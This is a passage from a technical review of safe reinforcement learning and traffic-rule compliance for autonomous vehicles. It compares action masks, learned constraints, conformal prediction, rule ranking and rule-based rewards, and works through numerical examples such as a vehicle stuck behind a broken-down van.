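Here sᵢ is the i-th scene. A distant car has little effect, because the scene with the most dangerous road users determines the result. The program always adds one absent car and one absent pedestrian, so that the vehicle allows for road users that have not yet appeared. Three visible cars, two pedestrians and one obstacle therefore give 4 × 3 × 1 = 12 scenes. When decisions were made every 0.1 seconds, the program became too slow for real time with more than seven cars and one pedestrian. Bouton and colleagues consider decisions every 0.5 seconds reasonable, and the program could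 also evaluate the scenes in parallel.

#### What taking the minimum does to the guarantee

The lowest of the individual avoidance probabilities can overstate the probability of avoiding everyone. If a vehicle faces five independent dangers with a risk of 0.01% each, the minimum is 0.9999, but the probability of avoiding all five is about 0.9995.

A more serious error can arise because the probability for each scene is calculated assuming the safest continuation for that scene alone. Suppose that holding speed takes the ego vehicle to a point where it can avoid a car from the left only by accelerating and a car from the right only by braking. Holding speed then has a probability of 1 in the scene with the left car, because the vehicle could accelerate afterwards, and also in the scene with the right car, because it could brake. The minimum is therefore 1, although a collision is unavoidable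 because the vehicle cannot do both.

Including a car and a pedestrian in the same calculation prevents this conflict within the pair, but not between two cars or two pedestrians, so the original guarantee does not carry over to crowded junctions. Bouton and colleagues warn instead that taking the minimum could be too conservative in a crowd. Both problems are possible because the minimum ignores helpful as well as dangerous interactions between scenes.

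#### Cars that the sensors cannot see

The model checker treats the positions of all road users as known. To deal with sensor errors and blocked views, Bouton and colleagues trained five neural networks that retain information from past observations. Each network estimates where the car and the pedestrian are and how likely they are to be present. The networks were trained on different parts of a set of 3,000 simulated 40-second recordings. When an obstacle hides part of the road, the estimated probability of a hidden car rises over time, because one could have arrived since the area was last visible.

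The program treats the five estimates as possible states and averages the action values over them. For example, if an action has a value of 0.9 in four of the states and 0.4 in the fifth, its average is 0.8. This method assumes that the vehicle will see everything at the next step, so the agent has no reason to creep forward just to get a better view. Bouton and colleagues argue that it gets a better view anyway as it moves towards its goal. The safety probabilities now also depend on how well the networks estimate what is hidden, and no bound covers their errors.

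#### Results in five scenarios

The tests used 10,000 simulations at a T-junction, where the ego vehicle started from a standstill.

| Scenario | Main finding |
|---|---|
| One car, noisy sensors | All drivers took similar times, and the unconstrained agent collided more often than the rule-based driver with the networks |
| One car hidden by an obstacle | The networks reduced collisions, and the constrained agent had none |
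| One car that yields to a pedestrian | The unconstrained agent was fastest and collided most |
| One car that yields to the ego vehicle | The unconstrained agent was fastest and collided most |
| Steady flow of cars and pedestrians, noise and obstacles | The constrained agent was about as fast as the unconstrained one and much safer |

The drivers constrained by the mask had no collisions. In the last scenario, the unconstrained agent was about twice as fast as the rule-based driver, so the constrained agent also had a large advantage over hand-written rules. However, that rule-based driver was very cautious.

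These results suggest that the errors from taking the minimum are rare in this simulator. The results are less informative about real traffic, because Bouton and colleagues built the simulator from the traffic model itself and trained the five networks in it.

### Learned constraints without a table of states

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) object in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that Bouton and colleagues' probability model does not suit continuous, high-dimensional problems. Interpolation allows the model's table to handle continuous positions, so the number of variables is the greater obstacle. LSTC, the alternative that Hu, Chen and colleagues propose, needs no table and lets the agent control steering and acceleration directly.

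The short-term constraint covers the next five steps. Hand-written limits on speed, time to collision and heading define which states are safe, and a neural network learns to recognise sequences that leave the safe states. The long-term constraint limits the expected combined number of collisions and lane departures in a journey.

Both constraints work as penalties. The agent learns from

advantage − λ_l × cost advantage − λ_s × B

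The advantage measures how much better an action is than the agent's average choice, and the cost advantage measures how much higher its expected costs are. B is the network's output, which should be positive when the sequence is unsafe. The weights λ_l and λ_s start at 0.1 and 0.5 and increase while the agent violates the corresponding constraint. With invented values of 1 for the advantage, 0.5 for the cost advantage and 2 for B, the result is 1 − 0.05 − 1 = −0.05, so the agent becomes slightly less likely to choose that action, though nothing prevents it from doing so.

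In the MetaDrive simulator, the vehicle reached its destination in 91% of tests on unfamiliar roads, compared with 71% for the same learning algorithm without constraints and 78% for the best of the other safe-learning methods. The average cost per run fell from 15.25 without constraints to 1.31. Another method had a similar cost of 1.57 but reached the destination in only 27% of tests.

A cost of 1.31 still means more than one collision or lane departure per run. At intersections, LSTC succeeded in all 50 tests with an average cost of 0.64, so some runs counted as successes must have included a collision or lane departure. The method appears useful for training a safer driver, but it has no equivalent of an accepted collision risk of one in 10,000.

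### Estimating the risk from data

Brorholt and colleagues keep the mask and learn its transition probabilities while the agent trains. The designer only has to specify which transitions are possible. The program counts how often each one occurs and calculates a range for its probability. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the threshold is 20%, a cautious mask blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. More data narrows the range, and the program normally updates the mask every 1,000 runs.

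A cautious mask can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe. The agent therefore explores at random in 5% of its steps, during which it may also take forbidden actions. This is harmless in a simulator but hard to justify on a road. In an aircraft task, about 8% of the final policy's runs were unsafe despite a threshold of 5%. The program often found no action that met the threshold and had to allow those closest to the safest one. The experiments did not include road traffic, where the amount of data needed would be a major difficulty. Showing that an action leads directly to a collision less than once in 10,000 times takes about 30,000 observations without a collision.

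*Conformal prediction* instead uses past errors to set a limit. Given 500 past errors and one new error from the same source, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 501. It therefore has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the 451st smallest past error. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses this method to choose a threshold for the predicted probability of failure. A fallback controller takes over if that probability reaches the threshold at any step of a planned action sequence. The guarantee requires new situations to come from the same distribution as the calibration data.

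In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to the safety margin of a cruise controller. The required gap is 3 metres plus the distance covered in 1.5 seconds. They used 500 recorded steps to calculate an initial extra margin equivalent to about 9 centimetres, which the program could increase during driving. In 94.3% of simulated runs, the vehicle kept the required gap throughout, compared with 74.4% for a filter that relied on a single model of the vehicle and had no extra margin.

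A filter that had to satisfy eight vehicle models at once did better still, at 99.0%. In a separate test, 162 of 180 runs succeeded with a well-chosen fixed margin and 158 with the adaptive one, so the advantage of continual adjustment is unproven. The 10% error limit applies to a single 0.1-second step, not to a full run of 500 steps.

A risk limit can also help a planner that has learned by imitating an expert driver. *CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) tests each of the planner's possible paths against several predicted movements of every road user. Among the paths whose predicted risk is within a fixed limit, the vehicle follows the one closest to the planner's first choice. Li, Que and colleagues accept some risk because the predicted movements cover much of the road near a junction, and avoiding all of them would rule out most paths on which the vehicle keeps moving. Bouton and colleagues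 give a similar reason.

Their method multiplies the probabilities of avoiding each road user, so five collision risks of 0.01% add up to about 0.05%. It also checks the same path against all road users, so it doesn't try to accelerate for one car while braking for another. The multiplication treats road users as independent, although they react to each other.

Li and colleagues compared predicted risks with how often simulated vehicles collided when they held a constant speed. A predicted risk of 35% corresponded to an observed rate of 24%, so the predictions were cautious. The limit they chose corresponded to an observed rate of about 20%. This is far higher than Bouton and colleagues' 0.01%, but it assumes that the vehicle keeps following the same path, whereas the program tests the path again at every decision. With only the vehicle's own sensors, this selection raised the planner's driving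 score from 57.6 to 62.9 on 85 simulated routes. Adding detections from roadside sensors raised it to 70.7.

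## Situations the rules and predictions do not cover

A vehicle can stay within its accepted risk of collision and still fail because its rules do not fit the road in front of it. Mokhtari and Wagner object that rule-based constraints need full knowledge of the environment, and Bouton and colleagues object that such constraints rely on an abstraction that is hard to design. The abstraction is the set of categories, such as "lane", "queue" or "parked car", that an engineer uses to describe traffic before writing tests about it.

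Both objections concern coverage, the range of situations in which the check gives a correct and usable answer. Coverage can fail for four reasons:

- *No rule exists.* A check written for motorways has no test for a school bus with flashing lights.
- *A rule should be broken.* A solid line forbids pulling out, but a broken-down van blocks the lane.
- *Rules conflict.* An ambulance approaches from behind, and the ego vehicle can make room only by leaving its lane.
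- *A fact is missing.* The right action depends on whether the car ahead has broken down or is waiting in a queue, but the sensors measure only that it is standing still.

### How much of traffic law engineers have written as tests

Most research covers only a subset of the traffic rules, such as those for motorways or basic traffic signals, according to the survey by Manas and colleagues. The formalised rules include safe following distances, overtaking restrictions, right of way and traffic lights. Encoding one country's full traffic code and keeping it current would be a huge task, and the rules differ between countries. Turning right at a red light, for example, is legal in most US states but illegal in some countries.

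A mask permits any action that no test forbids, so a missing rule makes it too lenient. At the school bus, the collision forecast would still stop the ego vehicle for a child already on the road, but not for children who might run out.

Manas and colleagues describe a system by Cai and colleagues that retrieves the relevant law during driving and has a large language model interpret it, so that the vehicle stops for a school bus. But the model may invent rules or misread exceptions. In a safer method, legal experts write rules in a restricted form of English, which a program translates into temporal logic. This makes the translation predictable, but someone still has to write every rule.

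*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that used the CARLA simulator. More than 80% of the studies relied on model-free methods, in which the agent learns which actions earn reward without learning to predict how the traffic will move. Such an agent has no forecast to compare with a rule, so a designer has to add a source of forecasts. Model-free agents can still be checked, as Isele and colleagues' deep Q-networks were during training, so the figure does not show how many agents drive unchecked. Delavari and colleagues list safety guarantees among the field's persistent problems, although CARLA now includes a safety module based on RSS.

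### A solid line and a broken-down van

Suppose that the ego vehicle is on a road with one lane in each direction and a solid line between them. A van has broken down in its lane. The check forbids crossing the line and requires every action to leave room for a safe stop. The ego vehicle approaches at 10 m/s, with the brakes and decision interval of the earlier obstacle example:

1. At 40 metres from the van, the check permits driving on and slowing down. It forbids pulling out because of the line.
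2. At 8 metres, as in that example, the check forbids driving on as well, and the vehicle brakes.
3. At a standstill, driving on would hit the van and pulling out would cross the line. Only waiting remains.

The van does not move, so the next decision has the same result and the ego vehicle stays stuck. The fallback action does not help, because the vehicle uses it only when the check forbids every action, and the check allows waiting.

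Changing the reward does not help either. If each step of waiting carries a penalty of 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the return from waiting forever is −10. Raising the penalty to 10 per step lowers the return to −1,000, but the agent still waits because it has no other action. Accepting a higher probability of collision does not help because the ban on crossing the line applies however small the risk is. In a test, this run would count as a timeout and leave the collision rate at zero.

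A planner by Han and colleagues, which Manas and colleagues also describe, recognises no-passing zones and disables lane changes for overtaking there. Without an exception for blocked lanes, it would stop behind the van too.

#### What an exception needs

In earlier work that the survey covers, Manas and Paschke layer exceptions on top of each basic rule. Their example is a ban on crossing a solid line, with an exception for passing a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". The system can then record both the crossing and the exception that justified it.

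An engineer still has to turn "with caution" into numbers. If passing the van means driving 25 metres, mostly in the oncoming lane, the ego vehicle needs five seconds when accelerating from a standstill at 2 m/s². An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 69 metres in that time, so the road must be clear for about 95 metres ahead, plus a safety margin. If the van blocks that view, the ego vehicle would have to move partly across the line before it could check whether crossing is allowed.

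This example supports a weaker version of Mokhtari and Wagner's objection. A check requires only the facts that its rules mention, not full knowledge of the environment. Checking the plain ban requires the type of line and the ego vehicle's position. Checking the exception also requires establishing that the van has stalled, that no car is coming and that the sensors can see far enough to confirm this. Each exception makes the rule fit real driving better but adds facts that the vehicle may get wrong. It also adds categories that someone has to define, such as "stalled vehicle", and Bouton and colleagues point to this difficulty.

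Some useful violations are harder to write down as exceptions. At a four-way stop, human drivers often creep forward to signal that they intend to go, which can be a violation if they do it too early. Manas and colleagues note that an automated vehicle that never does this might wait forever.

### Breaking the least important rule

Writing exceptions one at a time becomes impractical as rules are added, because with twelve rules a vehicle can break 4,095 combinations of them. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) ranks the rules instead. Its planner compares possible paths by the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second.

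The planner uses *signal temporal logic* to measure how badly a path breaks each rule. It sorts these measurements into levels, with 0 for no violation. Without levels, a path that exceeds the speed limit by 0.5 km/h would rank above one that exceeds it by 1 km/h, no matter how badly the first path broke the less important rules.

Their main example also involves a broken-down vehicle. It has three rules, in descending order of importance: avoid collisions, make progress and stay in the lane. The planner combines the three levels into one total:

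total = 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane

The multipliers are large enough that no combination of lower-ranked violations can outweigh a higher-ranked one. The last column of the table recalculates the total with the lane rule ranked above progress, so the formula becomes 32 × collision + 8 × lane + progress.

| Path | Collision | Progress | Lane | Total | Total with lane above progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
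| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 17 |
| Passes with the most progress but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 25 |
| Stays in the lane without a collision | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Stays in the lane and hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 | 36 |

With the original ranking, the path that passes the vehicle and returns has the lowest total. If the lane rule ranks above progress, staying behind the vehicle has the lowest total, and the ego vehicle is stuck again.

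Their larger experiments used twelve rules, with staying in the lane ranked sixth and keeping to the schedule last. The rule about keeping traffic flowing does not apply behind a slow vehicle, so a planner with this ranking would presumably wait behind the van, as it would under the strict mask. A planner with only the three-rule ranking would overtake the van, but it would also drive on the wrong side of the road to overtake a queue at a red light if the oncoming lane were free. Ranking settles conflicts between rules, but a rule's proper rank can depend on the situation, so the designer still needs some exceptions.

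#### Finding the best path

The planner simulates 1,000 random variations of steering and acceleration, shifts towards those with low totals, and repeats this for 20 rounds with fewer variations each time. It looks three seconds ahead and predicts that other road users will keep a constant velocity.

Halder and colleagues tested the planner on 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of traffic situations for testing planners. It took 0.38 seconds on average to find a path. Optimising one rule after another took 4.9 seconds and found no valid path in 51.3% of the scenarios. In the rest, the two methods found paths of nearly the same quality. In their demonstration, the planner replans every 0.2 seconds, which is less than the 0.38 seconds it needs on average, so it would have to run faster to drive a real car this way.

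In the demonstration, a left turn at a busy junction, the ego vehicle moved aside for an ambulance, returned to its lane and braked hard when another driver cut in front of it. This shows that the ranking can produce sensible behaviour in a complicated case. The comparison on 1,750 scenarios measures how well and how quickly the planner minimises violations, but not how often a vehicle driven this way would collide.

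#### Prices and prohibitions

This planner penalises rule violations in a strict order but does not forbid them. Even a collision only carries a very large penalty, so the planner would choose a path with a collision if every other path it had simulated was at least as bad. Halder and colleagues therefore intend it for situations in which an ordinary planner cannot satisfy every rule. They also recommend that a human operator or an automated verifier approve each path. Without approval, the vehicle carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

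A designer could use the same ranking in an action mask that keeps only the actions with the lowest total for collisions and other high-ranked rules. Some action always has the lowest total, so the mask would always leave at least one. The agent could choose freely among the remaining actions, but it would still need a separate plan for when even the best action is dangerous.

### Rules that apply beyond the forecast

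Sometimes a vehicle breaks a rule because it detects too late that the rule is about to apply. Suppose it is overtaking a long truck as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. A planner that predicts only two seconds ahead may react too late for the vehicle to finish overtaking or drop back before the sign.

Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this with a *critic*, a neural network that estimates how much reward the vehicle will collect from a given state. The reward depends on how well the vehicle keeps a traffic rule, so a low estimate is a sign of a later violation. A conventional planner generates possible two-second paths, discards those that would cause a collision or that the car cannot follow, and uses the critic's estimates to choose among the rest.

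The researchers trained the critic separately on three German motorway rules: keep a safe distance, do not drive faster than traffic in the lanes to the left, and stay in the rightmost lane at a no-overtaking sign. Training took 20,000 steps for each rule and used 100 drone recordings of German motorways. None of the recordings contained a no-overtaking sign, so the researchers added one to each at a random position.

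In the example shown, a planner without the critic reacted to the sign from 50 metres away. With the critic, the estimates began to fall at about 70 metres, and sooner in the left lane, where the vehicle has further to move. At 25 m/s, the extra 20 metres give the vehicle 0.8 seconds more. The vehicle covers the full 70 metres in 2.8 seconds, about as long as Hoel and colleagues' truck needed for a lane change alone, so it would have no time left to finish overtaking.

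Part of the improvement with the critic may also come from detecting the sign sooner. The critic received the distance to the sign from up to 100 metres away, while the planner without it could detect the sign only from 50 metres. A fair test would use the same sensor range for both.

The critic was least reliable for the rule about traffic on the left, probably because that rule depends on how several other vehicles behave. Huang and colleagues support their conclusions mainly with maps of the critic's estimates and do not report how many violations it prevented, so it is unclear how much better the vehicle would obey the rules in traffic.

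This design forbids only collisions and impossible movements. The planner can still choose a path that breaks one of the three traffic rules, but that path receives a penalty. This would help with the van if the reward for progress outweighed the penalty for crossing the line. The designer has to set that balance.

### Changing a rule without retraining

During the 2022 Winter Olympics, Beijing reserved some traffic lanes for participants. An agent trained before the announcement would not have learned the restriction. *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows how to add such a rule to an existing agent.

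The deep Q-network chooses a target lane and an acceleration. Before the vehicle acts, the system computes the path to the target and checks it against traffic law written in temporal logic. If the path breaks the law, a rule-based planner generates several alternatives and picks the best one that is legal and safe. If the planner finds no legal path, the vehicle continues along the last path that passed the check. The system still forbids actions, because it overrides the network's choice.

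In a CARLA simulation of a three-lane road, the ego vehicle approached a slower car from behind, and the agent chose to move into the reserved lane on the left. The check rejected this move. The backup planner considered eight paths and moved the vehicle into the right lane instead.

A second simulation tested three rules for the distance that the ego vehicle must leave before it moves back in front of a car it has overtaken. The first rule required 12 metres, the second required 18 − 1.5 × Δv metres, where Δv is how much faster the ego vehicle is in metres per second, and the third required whichever distance was larger. If the ego vehicle is 6 m/s faster, the rules require 12, 9 and 12 metres respectively. If it is 2 m/s faster, they require 12, 15 and 15 metres. The agent tried to move back too early under all three rules, and each time the backup planner kept the vehicle in its lane until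 the manoeuvre was legal.

These cases show that an engineer can change the traffic rules without changing the neural network. They are weak evidence of how often the method works, because each case had only one other vehicle and Liu and colleagues assumed accurate predictions of its movements.

The method also works better for adding restrictions than for removing them. Liu and colleagues trained their agent to obey some common laws, such as traffic lights. If a police officer waved cars through a red light, deleting the red-light rule from the check would not make the vehicle go, because the agent has learned to stop and stopping would still be legal. For the same reason, an exception for the van helps only if the agent selects the action it allows. An agent trained under the ban without the exception would need more training first, as with any loosened mask.

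### Traffic rules as a reward for vision-language-action models

Newer driving systems often use a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes in camera images and text and produces driving commands and a written explanation. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) describes training one with three checks based on the UK Highway Code. The checks cover driving at a suitable speed, keeping a safe following distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists.

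The model first learned to imitate an automated driver from about 20,000 CARLA images. In the next stage, it proposed four possible actions for each image. A simple vehicle model predicted the short-term result of each action, and a program tested that result against the rules. Each rule that applied gave a score of +1 if the action kept it and −1 if the action broke it. The reward was

average score + 0.05 × share of rules kept − squared difference from the expert's action

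Suppose two rules apply. An action that follows both but differs from the expert's by 0.5 earns 1 + 0.05 − 0.25 = 0.80, while one that matches the expert's but breaks one rule earns 0 + 0.025 = 0.025. The model therefore learns to depart from the expert where the expert broke a rule.

The best version raised the share of rule checks passed from 92.9% to 97.6% on about 3,600 new images. The table shows how much this varied between rules. The scores are averages over the images in which each rule applied.

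| Rule | Score after imitation | Score after training with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable speed | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Safe following distance | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Giving way | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The model trained only by imitation never slowed down when it had to give way, a failure that the overall pass rate of 92.9% does not show. It drove at a suitable speed in only 43.6% of the images with icy roads, and training with the rules raised this to 100%. A score of 0.80 for following distance means the model still broke the rule in about one image in ten.

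The rules only discourage violations here, and nothing blocks an illegal action once training has finished. Changing a rule also requires more training, unlike in the Olympic lane study, and that training can affect how well the agent follows other rules. When Dagda and colleagues removed the speed rule from the reward, violations of the give-way rule rose from 0% to 5.4%, even though the reward still included that rule.

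These results all come from recorded images. The model never drove the vehicle, so the study does not show whether small errors would build up over a journey or how often the vehicle would collide. The rules may be most useful for improving the model's proposals, with a separate check to block any that still break the rules.

### When the sensors do not supply the facts

None of these methods can apply a rule correctly without the facts the rule depends on. In Dagda and colleagues' study, a second vision-language model supplied facts such as whether a pedestrian was waiting to cross. If that model missed the pedestrian, the program would treat the give-way rule as inactive and leave it out of both the reward and the score. The test could therefore give a good result for an image in which the vehicle should have stopped.

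Missing information can also lead researchers to simplify a rule. Huang and colleagues left out some exceptions to the rule about traffic on the left because their recordings lacked broad lane markings and ramps. Even with perfect sensors, a check built on the simplified rule would reject some legal driving near a motorway entrance.

Manas and colleagues describe a method that uses the rest of the scene to predict which kinds of object the sensors have probably missed. On recorded traffic, its first guess was right about 87% of the time. This is accurate enough to justify slowing down, but far too unreliable to establish that the oncoming lane is empty.

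Other drivers' intentions are harder still, because no sensor measures them directly. Gressenbuch and Althoff trained a neural network to estimate whether another vehicle is about to break a traffic rule. One warning sign is a car approaching a stop line too fast. According to the survey, the network improved the prediction of illegal lane changes and similar events on motorways. Such a warning would let a check like Wang and Althoff's change its assumptions about a driver before the violation instead of after it.
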